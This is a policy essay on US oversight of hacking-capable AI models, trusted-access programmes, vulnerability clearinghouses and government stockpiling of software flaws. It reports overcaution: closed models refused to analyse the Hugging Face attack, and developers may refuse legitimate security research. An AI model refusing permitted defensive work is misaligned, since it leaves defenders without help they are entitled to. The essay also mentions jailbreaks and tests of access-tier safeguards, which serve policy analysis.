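On 7 August, Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, to ask four agencies for the framework. The national cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued on 1 September.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks only for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, the rules for granting access and the legal basis. It says it does not seek the classified benchmark or the thresholds, which avoids the strongest argument for secrecy. It argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme it has not seen and that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify. It also argues that delay would defeat the purpose of the request, because new models go through the review every few weeks or months.

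The complaint contrasts the government's secrecy with what followed the attack on Hugging Face. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report and independent evaluators had published their own analysis. Yet those evaluators could not tell whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure. The comparison is a little generous to OpenAI, because the incident it was explaining was already public, but it shows that a company can describe a serious security failure in detail without waiting years.

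The White House science office sent the first records in mid-September, 132 pages that were almost entirely blacked out. Marcus could learn little from them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

The main answer came on 30 October, when the government withheld all 60 pages of the records it had found. Apart from the 46 pages of messages about trusted partners, Bot Mutiny describes two documents:

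- *Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models*, seven pages, dated 31 July.
- A draft executive order on AI security, also seven pages, dated 24 May. It includes discussion of legal authority between the national cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

The draft dates from nine days before the signing and is the only record the government cited when asked for the framework's legal basis. Withholding legal advice is normal, but it leaves the public without an official explanation of which law the framework rests on.

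The government's grounds for withholding the framework itself look more doubtful. One is the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. The government warned in its letter that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", which is hard to reconcile with the official's description of the framework as unclassified in August. The official may have been speaking loosely, or the government may have classified some or all of it later. The government also cites the exemption for internal deliberations and presidential communications, which fits a draft better than a finished document that officials have already reviewed with private companies.

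These are arguments for a judge, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on them by 6 November.

### Whether the review is legible and bounded

In Ball's sense, the order is partly legible and the framework is not legible at all. A start-up might, for example, be about to finish a closed model roughly as good at hacking as GPT-5.6. Its lawyers could learn from the order that hacking ability matters, that the NSA director makes the key decision and that the company may ask for a determination. They could not work out whether the model is covered, when an answer would arrive or which of the company's customers could become trusted partners. As hightechir points out, a company can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government.

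The government could fix most of these problems without revealing the threshold or helping anyone attack a computer. It could publish the framework, the criteria for trusted partners and a deadline for determinations, and name each reviewed model once it is on sale.

The review does better on being bounded, at least on paper. The order names one ability, caps the government's early access at 30 days and gives officials no power to stop a release. These limits are less firm in practice. The phrase "national security risks" may have widened the list of abilities, and the 30 days cover only one stage of the process. The lack of power to block a release is also a weaker limit when the government could use export controls to push a company to accept a longer delay than the order provides for.

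It is also unclear how many models the government will want to see. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August that "we want access to all the models" but did not say which companies were taking part. Some of this access is unavoidable, because the NSA has to test a model to find out whether it is above the threshold. But the order provides the 30 days of access only for covered models, and the NSA, which hacks foreign systems, has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. The order requires limits on how the government may use the models it receives. Those limits are supposed to be in the seven-page framework, so the public cannot check whether they would stop the NSA from using a company's unreleased model for its own operations.

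## Delayed release and early access for chosen defenders

Under the June order, a developer can give a covered model to trusted partners before selling it to the public, which is called a staggered release. The partners use their head start to find flaws in their own software, write patches and get them onto their customers' machines, ideally before everyone else has the model. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to chosen partners for this reason, while OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 for 13 days in June and July at the government's request.

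### When a head start helps

A head start protects a machine only if its owner installs the patch before attackers get an equally capable model somewhere else. For each flaw, the condition is

time to find + time to check and report + time to patch + time to install < time until attackers catch up

Attackers don't have to wait for the developer to launch its model, because they can use an open-weight model, jailbreak a rival company's product, steal the unreleased model or take over a partner's account.

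The dates below are invented. The two flaws differ only in how long someone takes to check the model's report and pass it on.

| Event | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| Partners get the model | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| The model finds the flaw | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| The maintainers receive a checked report | Day 40 | Day 100 |
| The patch is ready | Day 70 | Day 130 |
| Most machines have the patch | Day 140 | Day 200 |
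| An equally capable open-weight model appears | Day 150 | Day 150 |

The delay works for flaw A, with ten days to spare. For flaw B, attackers have 50 days in which most machines are still vulnerable. Hiring more people to check reports would close that gap, but holding the model back until day 200 or day 500 would not, because attackers have their own model by then.

Even flaw A is not completely safe, because attackers can study its patch for 70 days before most machines have it.

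### How fast repairs went after Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and 143 days later Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, which scored similarly on a test based on known vulnerabilities. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by three to seven months, and this gap is near the middle of that range. GLM-5.3 was still well behind at building exploits, so defenders had more time to prepare for complete attacks. But OpenAI opened GPT-5.5, which was comparable to Mythos Preview, to the public within weeks of the April announcement. From then on, the defenders' head start depended partly on how well OpenAI's filters worked.

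By convention, software makers get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. A maintainer who received a report after 30 May could therefore be within the deadline and still have no patch when GLM-5.3 came out. On 22 May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws in open-source software that it had not yet reported to anyone.

Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. The average for the whole backlog will probably be longer. As of 22 May, maintainers had not yet patched most of the serious flaws reported to them, and if the two-week average covers only patched flaws, it leaves out the slow cases. It also counts only the time until a patch is ready, and a hospital that can't switch off its systems may take much longer to install one.

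Across all severity levels, maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (about 6%) by the same date, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. A later count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found that 202 of the 2,736 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger (about 7%) were marked as fixed. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* compares those 202 fixes with the 26,153 findings that Anthropic had reported in total. The real number of fixes is likely higher, because some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, but it would have to be many times higher for most of the flaws to have been fixed.

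Companies that repair their own code did far better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and Firefox normally installs updates automatically. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. So a head start is most useful to organisations with paid programmers and automatic updates, and five months was not nearly enough for software that a few volunteers maintain.

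Attackers have so far made little visible use of the flaws. Garrity found that they had exploited 2 of 300 vulnerabilities discovered by Anthropic or its partners, and 14 of 1,061 that AI had discovered in the first half of 2026, roughly the usual rate for vulnerabilities of any origin. This might mean that the delay worked, that attackers already had more flaws than they needed, or that nobody noticed some of the attacks.

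### Who gets access

Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

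In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams access to its less capable models with fewer safeguards. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of some partners, and Todd notes that fewer than half of them said how many flaws they had patched.

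The merged programme has three tiers, with entry rules that anyone can read in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
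| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applying for the Defense tier must show a government photo ID and describe their work. To join the Red Team tier, a small firm without the usual industry credentials needs a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application together with the US government. Members of all tiers generally have to let Anthropic keep records of their use so it can look for misuse.

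Anthropic tested the tiers on a set of simulated multi-stage attacks. The publicly available model blocked every attempt at the first prompt, and the Defense tier blocked 46 of 50. The Red Team tier blocked none and completed 34, the same number as the model completed without safeguards. The Red Team tier still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware, but protection against attacks like those in the test comes entirely from vetting customers and monitoring their use.

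OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes what the company's models did with a published flaw at three levels of access. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit. The version for vetted defenders wrote one but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, also prepared the live attack. OpenAI meant this third version to refuse fewer requests, not to be much better at hacking than the others.

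In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits the user sets. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that OpenAI first released it to a small number of approved customers.

### Proposals for differential access

Staggered release is one form of differential access, a strategy of controlling who can use a model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Unequal access can continue after the public launch. For example, a bank might always have fewer restrictions than an anonymous customer.

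Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, support the company programmes but think they focus too much on providing access. A water utility with a powerful model still needs staff who can connect it to their systems and act on what it finds. The utility also has to pay for the model, and Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. The AI companies lack classified intelligence on which systems foreign hackers are targeting.

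They propose three jobs for the federal government:

- **Negotiate access.** A task force would identify the most important systems, and officials would then agree terms with AI developers for both the strongest models and cheaper ones.
- **Repair the government's own software.** Agencies would use AI to find and fix flaws in code that the government wrote for itself.
- **Automate defence.** Agencies would test AI systems that attack federal networks to find weaknesses, and others that suggest what a power company can do when it can't install a patch.

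The second proposal has the clearest case, since only the government can fix that code. The third would help most with the slow installation that undermines a head start. But both rely heavily on CISA, whose staff has been cut.

In *After Mythos*, another memo from the institute, Rosen and Covino add that restricting a model gives defenders an advantage only if agencies share information fast enough for them to patch in time. The June order includes a plan for a clearinghouse for this purpose.

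### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the planned launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model on 24 June with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The national cyber director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the release. A source told Axios that they made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

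On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the launch, but not that the government would approve each customer. OpenAI's own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), said only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which would not in itself give officials a veto. The withheld government emails about cleared partners begin on 25 June, the day before the release, which fits a veto better than simple notification.

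OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because such a process kept the best tools from users, developers, defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step and the best way to reach a wider launch within weeks. It also argued that the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete exploit by itself.

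CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had told the company it could go ahead. OpenAI widened the preview to users around the world and launched the model publicly on 9 July.

A White House official denied that there had been any approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that the timing and scope of releases were up to the companies. That is an accurate reading of the June order. But OpenAI had seen the government force two of Anthropic's models off the market two weeks before its own preview, so it had good reason to treat a request as more than optional. Quartz (2026) called the result a government-curated access list that went beyond the voluntary order.

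The thirteen-day preview gave defenders very little head start, because Anthropic takes longer than that on average to patch a single serious flaw, not counting the time users take to install the patch. The preview makes more sense as extra time for testing. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model. If that was the aim, officials had no obvious need to approve customers one by one, and with a published list of tests, OpenAI would have known what it had to do to launch.

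### What restriction costs

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from the Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, argues that restricting release gives a few companies and agencies control over a powerful technology and draws money and attention away from making systems harder to attack. The essay accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but it predicts that open models will catch up soon anyway and favors putting the effort into patching and resilience.

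The objection about effort is right about priorities, but restricting models and hardening systems don't have to compete. A delay is useful only because of the patching done during it, and Anthropic paired its restrictions with money for open-source security, including a later fund of $35 million in usage credits. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, supports trusted access and the government's 30-day review, and also recommends that Congress pay for repairs at small businesses, utilities and open-source projects. The US government has combined the two less well. It restricted models in June after proposing to cut CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027. The restrictions didn't cause the cut, but anyone who defends them as giving defenders time to patch has to explain who will do the patching.

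The objection that early access concentrates power is harder to answer. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security companies used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. A company that gets a model six months before its rivals can win their customers, even if its products are no better.

Restricting access also leaves out most defenders. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 partners, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Outsiders benefit indirectly when partners find flaws in common software, since a patch from Microsoft also protects a dentist's office outside Glasswing. But this does not help a company dealing with a break-in, as Hugging Face discovered when leading closed models refused to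 analyse the attack on it.

Giving more partners access also raises the risk that an attacker will get in. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner has a 0.1% chance per month of letting an attacker use its account. Over six months, the chance of this happening at least once is about 26% with 50 partners and 70% with 200. But a developer can cut off a stolen account, so this is much less serious than the theft of the model itself.

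**Small firms.** The October tiers resolve much of the complaint, because a regional hospital can now apply for the same models as a large bank. Price and staffing remain obstacles. Small organisations also often rely on security firms, which need separate approval before they can use the models for customers.

Independent researchers can join the Defense tier but not the one that covers building exploits. This restriction is awkward because a researcher may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw matters, as Anthropic's own team did with FreeBSD. Busy maintainers may ignore a report that lacks this proof.

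State law could make developers even more likely to refuse legitimate security requests. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills on advanced AI, four of which are now law. None makes researchers liable, but none protects authorised security research that uses an advanced model. Disclose.io infers that developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will have one more reason to refuse ambiguous requests. It recommends Connecticut's definition, under which a test that the system's owner has authorised is not a cyberattack. This would remove one reason to refuse, although developers would still have to verify the authorisation.

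**Foreign allies.** Glasswing had partners abroad from June, and BT was the first British company to join publicly (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*). Two days after that report, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. In July, Fable 5 was back on the market, but Mythos 5 was still available only to a narrow group of American organisations. The Stimson Center warns that countries which can lose access overnight may turn to Chinese models. American officials have reason to be careful about foreign partners, which they can't easily inspect or punish. But American companies run a lot of the same software as British ones, so BT may protect them too when it finds and reports a flaw.

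### Who should choose the partners

At present the companies choose most partners, and the US government has a say over the most sensitive ones under rules it has not published. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, gives a hypothetical example of what could go wrong. Officials could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject the Democratic National Committee. Nothing the government has made public would prevent or reveal this.

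Leaving the choice to the companies avoids that problem, but a developer has an interest in favouring its biggest customers. Developers should probably still handle the applications, because they can see how people use the model and can switch off an account within minutes. The government could share what it knows about threats and, if it gave written reasons, object to an applicant on security grounds. An independent body, like the one Anthropic suggested in April, could hear appeals from applicants whom either the developer or the government had turned down.

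All of them should apply the same published test. It could start with how many people a breach of the applicant's systems would harm, which is roughly how Anthropic chose its June partners. The applicant should also be able to repair what it finds, or have an agreement with someone who can, because a partner that only sends more reports to overworked volunteers wastes the head start. The test would also require account security and proof of authorisation, for which Anthropic's published rules offer a model. Two party committees with similar systems, or two similar banks, would then get the same answer. An allied country's grid operator would qualify on the same terms as an American one unless officials could point to a specific risk.

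If the developer published the partners' names straight away, thieves might learn whose accounts to attack. The developer could publish them on the day of the public launch instead, along with the number of flaws each partner had found and fixed.

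## Who receives the vulnerabilities, and the state's interest in keeping them

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and its partners knew of thousands of unfixed software flaws. A software company can use a list of such flaws to make repairs. A government can too, but its spies can also use the list to get into foreign computers. It therefore matters which officials receive the reports, and whether anything stops them from using a flaw before the software's maker can patch it.

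### From discovery to an installed patch

If a model finds a flaw in software that offices use to share documents, a government can get involved at every stage until customers have installed a patch.

| Stage | What happens | Where the state can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A model scans the code and reports a possible flaw | An agency runs its own scan or buys the flaw from a broker |
| Validation | Someone reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is | A government clearinghouse checks the report |
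| Disclosure | The finder tells the software's maker | A law requires a copy for the state, or an agency keeps its own discovery secret |
| Patch | The maker corrects the code | The state provides engineers or advises which flaws to fix first |
| Installation | Customers update their machines | CISA orders civilian federal agencies to update, while spies attack foreign machines that haven't |

A leaked vulnerability report does the most damage after validation, because by then it often includes a working exploit. Giving software makers less time before disclosure can shorten the wait for a patch. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, will cut its disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*.

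Shorter deadlines only help if software makers can meet them. ProPublica, in a story that Techdirt republished, described a May 2026 Microsoft presentation about Mythos Preview. In April alone, the model had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program. A manager told engineers they were in "a mad dash" because the model was finding flaws faster than they could fix them. Even a company as rich as Microsoft can fall behind, so someone has to decide which flaws to fix first, and the US government has offered to help.

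### The clearinghouse and Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) of the White House order of June 2026 gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Participation is voluntary. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop different groups from scanning the same code, find and check flaws, decide which are most urgent, and help distribute patches. The Treasury had to consult the national cyber director, CISA and the NSA.

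The administration announced the result, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline, but The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* described it as already operating. The White House (2026) wrote that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities from many industries and to coordinate checks on them, but gave no count of flaws received or fixed. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that CISA and the Treasury released a reporting tool in August that identifies duplicate reports and helps with validation.

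Ten banks that run the same model on the same open-source library will probably find many of the same flaws, and without a check for duplicates, a volunteer maintainer may get ten reports about each one. A senior official said at the launch that the aim was to avoid wasting resources in this way, and that a team of government and industry engineers would then rank and fix the flaws. Egypt Independent's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026), which carries CNN's report of the briefing, adds that the White House would not name the companies involved.

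Specialists doubt that the programme can deliver much of this. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. Hsiao (2026), in *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap*, reports that analysts asked from the start whether it could get flaws fixed, since finding more was no longer the difficulty. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That help would still be valuable to a regional hospital with two IT staff, who cannot read hundreds of security bulletins a week.

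Companies also have to trust the clearinghouse with their most sensitive information. Two weeks after the launch, the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that the administration had not explained how to join, how it would keep reports confidential or how it would set priorities. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says success depends on whether industry trusts the system enough to share what it finds. By 8 September, the law firm Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) described a "narrowed implementation".

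The Department of War runs Gold Eagle together with the Treasury and CISA, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. This is one reason for distrust, because the department includes the NSA. Secretary Pete Hegseth promised at the launch to "relentlessly patch vulnerabilities", and the department has its own networks to protect. But section 2(d) does not forbid an agency from using a reported flaw in an attack while the maker works on the patch, so a company deciding whether to report has to guess whether officials would do that.

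### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process for software flaws that its own agencies find or buy. Officials from several departments decide whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it for spying, police work or cyberattacks. "Equities" means the departments' competing interests. The White House published the current rules in November 2017.

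Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: Defense (now War), Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA provides the secretariat. When an agency submits a flaw, the secretariat tells the others within one working day, and they have five working days to accept the agency's recommendation or object to it. If they cannot settle a disagreement, the board votes. The board reconsiders every year the flaws it has decided to keep.

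The board considers how many people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how much damage an attack could do and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these against what the flaw would let the government learn or do, and whether there is another way to do it. It also considers how American companies and allied governments would react if they learned that the government had kept the flaw secret. The rules favour disclosure unless there is an overriding need to use the flaw.

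The exceptions weaken this presumption. An agreement with a foreign government or a private supplier can prevent disclosure, so an agency can avoid the board by buying the use of a flaw without the right to reveal it. Something similar happened under the earlier rules in 2016, when the FBI paid an outside party to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. The board also does not vote on flaws that researchers already intend to disclose quickly. Most reports to Gold Eagle should fall into that category. This exception is sensible, but it means the board would not monitor how agencies used those flaws before disclosure.

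The published figures show little. In 2015 the NSA said that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. The intelligence agencies' first public annual count covers 2023, when the government disclosed 39 flaws, but it omits the number kept. In 2016 Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, tried to estimate that number from public evidence. Fortune (2016) reports that he asked an audience of hackers to guess the size of the NSA's stockpile. Most guessed hundreds, and nobody guessed dozens, which was closer to Healey's own estimate.

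A small stockpile can still do great harm, because one flaw in Windows exposes a large share of the world's office computers.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. An attacker could use it to run commands on another machine without a password or anyone clicking a link. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency had used it for more than five years, that it produced a remarkable amount of intelligence, and that some had worried about what would happen if it got out.

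Microsoft patched the vulnerability on 14 March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, which had learned of a theft. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, EternalBlue. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, someone released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to copy itself from machine to machine, encrypted the files on each one and demanded a ransom.

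WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the health service's hospital and care trusts, and auditors estimated that patients lost 19,000 appointments. The British government later estimated that the attack cost the health service £92 million. Britain and the United States blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used the same exploit in NotPetya, which also spread with stolen passwords. US officials estimated that NotPetya cost $10 billion.

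The case supports arguments for both earlier disclosure and prompt patching. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the vulnerability in, say, 2012, nearly every Windows machine would probably have had the patch by 2017, and the thieves would have had nothing of value to publish. The harm from keeping it secret has to be weighed against five years of intelligence, whose value outsiders cannot judge. But the victims also had almost two months to install the patch, and disclosure alone would not have protected a hospital that never updated its computers.

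### Ball's argument from the state's incentives

Dean Ball built a case against heavy state control of models like Mythos on this conflict of interest. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Mythos does not create flaws. It makes existing ones much cheaper to find.
2. Companies that maintain software want to find flaws so that they can fix them.
3. Governments find and buy flaws too, but keep some for spying and attack. They are the only wholly legitimate actors with a reason to hide flaws.
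4. An overreaction to Mythos would take the form of more state control over such models.
5. It would therefore give more power over the best tool for finding flaws to the one legitimate actor that benefits when some flaws stay open.

Ball wants the United States government to be good at hacking. But if Microsoft used Mythos to find flaws that the NSA had kept from the company, he would happily accept the loss to the NSA in exchange for safer software.

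The second premise is a little too generous to companies. They want secure products, but fixing flaws costs money and delays new features, so a company may prefer not to know about them. The third premise is sound, and EternalBlue is good evidence for it.

But governments have a reason to disclose vulnerabilities, because they suffer from attacks too. The US government, for example, runs Windows. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) note in *After the Flood* that the NSA wanted to disclose some of the flaws it found because they were so dangerous. In January 2020 the agency told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows 10 checked digital signatures, and publicly took credit. Intelligence agencies can also learn which flaws foreign hackers are already using, which helps software companies decide what to fix first.

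The reply shows that a government has reasons to disclose, but the agency that decides may not feel them strongly enough. Take an invented flaw that gives an agency intelligence worth $20 million a year. There is a 5% chance each year that somebody else finds or steals it and causes $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is

0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million a year

so the country would be better off if the agency disclosed it. But if only a tenth of the damage falls on systems the agency cares about, its own expected loss is $5 million, and it will want to keep the flaw. The equities process tries to correct this by giving a vote to departments that represent banks, power companies and others who would pay.

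AI changes this calculation because, if many people have a strong model, the chance that someone else finds the flaw might rise from 5% to 30%. The agency's own expected loss would then be $30 million, and disclosure would make sense even from its narrow point of view. Widely available models would therefore weaken the conflict of interest that Ball describes.

The main worry is therefore exclusive access. An agency that has a new model while the public does not can find flaws that few others can, and those flaws stay valuable while the restriction lasts. Officials with that advantage have a reason to prolong it, even if they believe they are protecting the public. There is no evidence that this was why the White House refused to let Anthropic share Mythos more widely in the spring, and officials had ordinary reasons to be careful. Still, Ball's argument is a better case for keeping spy agencies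 out of release decisions than for having no restrictions on releases, because a civilian body with no hacking operations could delay a model without having this incentive.

### More flaws and shorter lives

Daniel ran the equities process from the White House under President Obama. He and Healey now argue that the United States must change how it keeps flaws for offensive operations because AI will find so many more of them. Their argument is plausible, since Mythos Preview found 231 critical or important flaws in one Microsoft product in a month, about six times as many as the government disclosed in 2023. If an agency got similar results and officials spent only 15 minutes on each flaw, the reviews would take about 58 hours of meetings a month for that product alone.

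Older proposals would help with part of the problem. Willcockson, in *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, wants Congress to put the process into law with coordinated disclosure as the default. The think tank Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch* sets out seven steps towards more transparency and accountability. A default matters more as the number of flaws grows, because it determines what happens to those that officials have no time to discuss. For instance, agencies could be required to disclose every AI-found flaw within a week unless one of them named a specific operation that needed it. The exception could expire after three months, since a yearly review is too slow if somebody else is likely to find the flaw by then.

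In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the underlying flaws each year. If r is the yearly chance of rediscovery, the chance that a flaw is still secret after t years is (1 − r)^t. At 5.7%, about 75% of flaws would stay secret for five years, as the one EternalBlue exploited did. If AI raised the rate to 50%, only about 3% would stay secret that long.

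The cryptographer Matthew Green thinks AI could leave governments with fewer exploits to use, according to *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Police and spies often hack a phone because they cannot break its encryption, and they buy the tools from companies that depend on undiscovered flaws. If phone makers use AI to find and patch flaws continuously, those companies may run out of exploits to sell.

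Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably speeding up the discovery of flaws and that the pace of exploitation has changed too. People in the trade disagree about what comes next. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, an article from the security firm Margin Research, d'Antoine (2026) calls the future of the offensive market one of the most hotly debated topics.

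Green's prediction seems most plausible for phones and browsers, whose makers are rich and can update them automatically. It is much less plausible for factory equipment, old routers and small open-source projects. WannaCry spread through a flaw that was already public, so an agency that loses its secret flaws can still break into places that patch slowly. Programmers and AI systems also introduce new flaws every day. Governments will probably keep fewer exploits and replace them more often.

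### China's reporting rule

The Chinese state learns of many security flaws before a patch exists. Under a rule in force since 1 September 2021, companies that make network products for the Chinese market must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rule also generally bars researchers from publishing details before a patch is available or giving unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

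A two-day deadline means that the ministry almost always hears about a serious flaw before users are safe. The government has shown that it expects to be told early. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free tool used in a huge number of programs, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain the tool. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told it promptly.

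In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry's database shares vulnerability reports with other government bodies. The reports can reach the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, which runs hacking operations. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days and that the new rule was a likely reason. Neither finding proves that hackers used a particular report, and Chinese researchers are very good at finding flaws, so the number of attacks might have risen without the rule. Still, spies with access to these reports would have to be unusually restrained not to use them.

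Ball writes that no other major cyber power is known to have anything like the American equities process, and gives China, Russia and Iran as examples. That is fair for those three, though Britain published its own version in 2018. The American system is clearly better for software makers, because no general law makes them report unpatched flaws to the state and the rules for the government's own flaws favour disclosure. Gold Eagle brings the two systems slightly closer because, although it is voluntary, it collects reports of unpatched flaws from private companies, and a department with hackers helps manage it. A published ban on offensive use would make the difference much clearer.

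Democracies can also move in this direction. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from Disclose.io, reported in August that a draft German reform would require the BSI, the country's civilian cybersecurity agency, to give zero-days to the BND, its foreign intelligence service. Researchers who want a flaw fixed would then have good reason not to report it to the BSI.

### Whether one agency should do all three jobs

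The NSA director already sets the threshold for covered models. The agency also attacks foreign computers, provides the secretariat for the equities process and consulted on setting up the clearinghouse. A respectable case for this arrangement is that the people who know most about breaking into systems are the best at judging whether a model can do it and which flaws are urgent. Britain keeps its National Cyber Security Centre inside GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, partly for this reason, and companies still work with it.

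But the NSA can share its expertise without making the decisions. It could write classified test questions and warn the clearinghouse when foreign hackers start using a flaw. A civilian body could decide which models need special treatment, and CISA could receive the flaws under a rule against using any report for an attack. Flaws that agencies find using a company's unreleased model would need stricter treatment than ordinary ones, since the company gave the agencies access for a safety review. The simplest rule would require agencies to disclose all of these flaws.

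An inspector general with the right clearances could check the access logs and publish how many flaws the government had kept, how long it had kept them, and how many it had used before disclosing them. An adversary could not learn from those totals which products were vulnerable.

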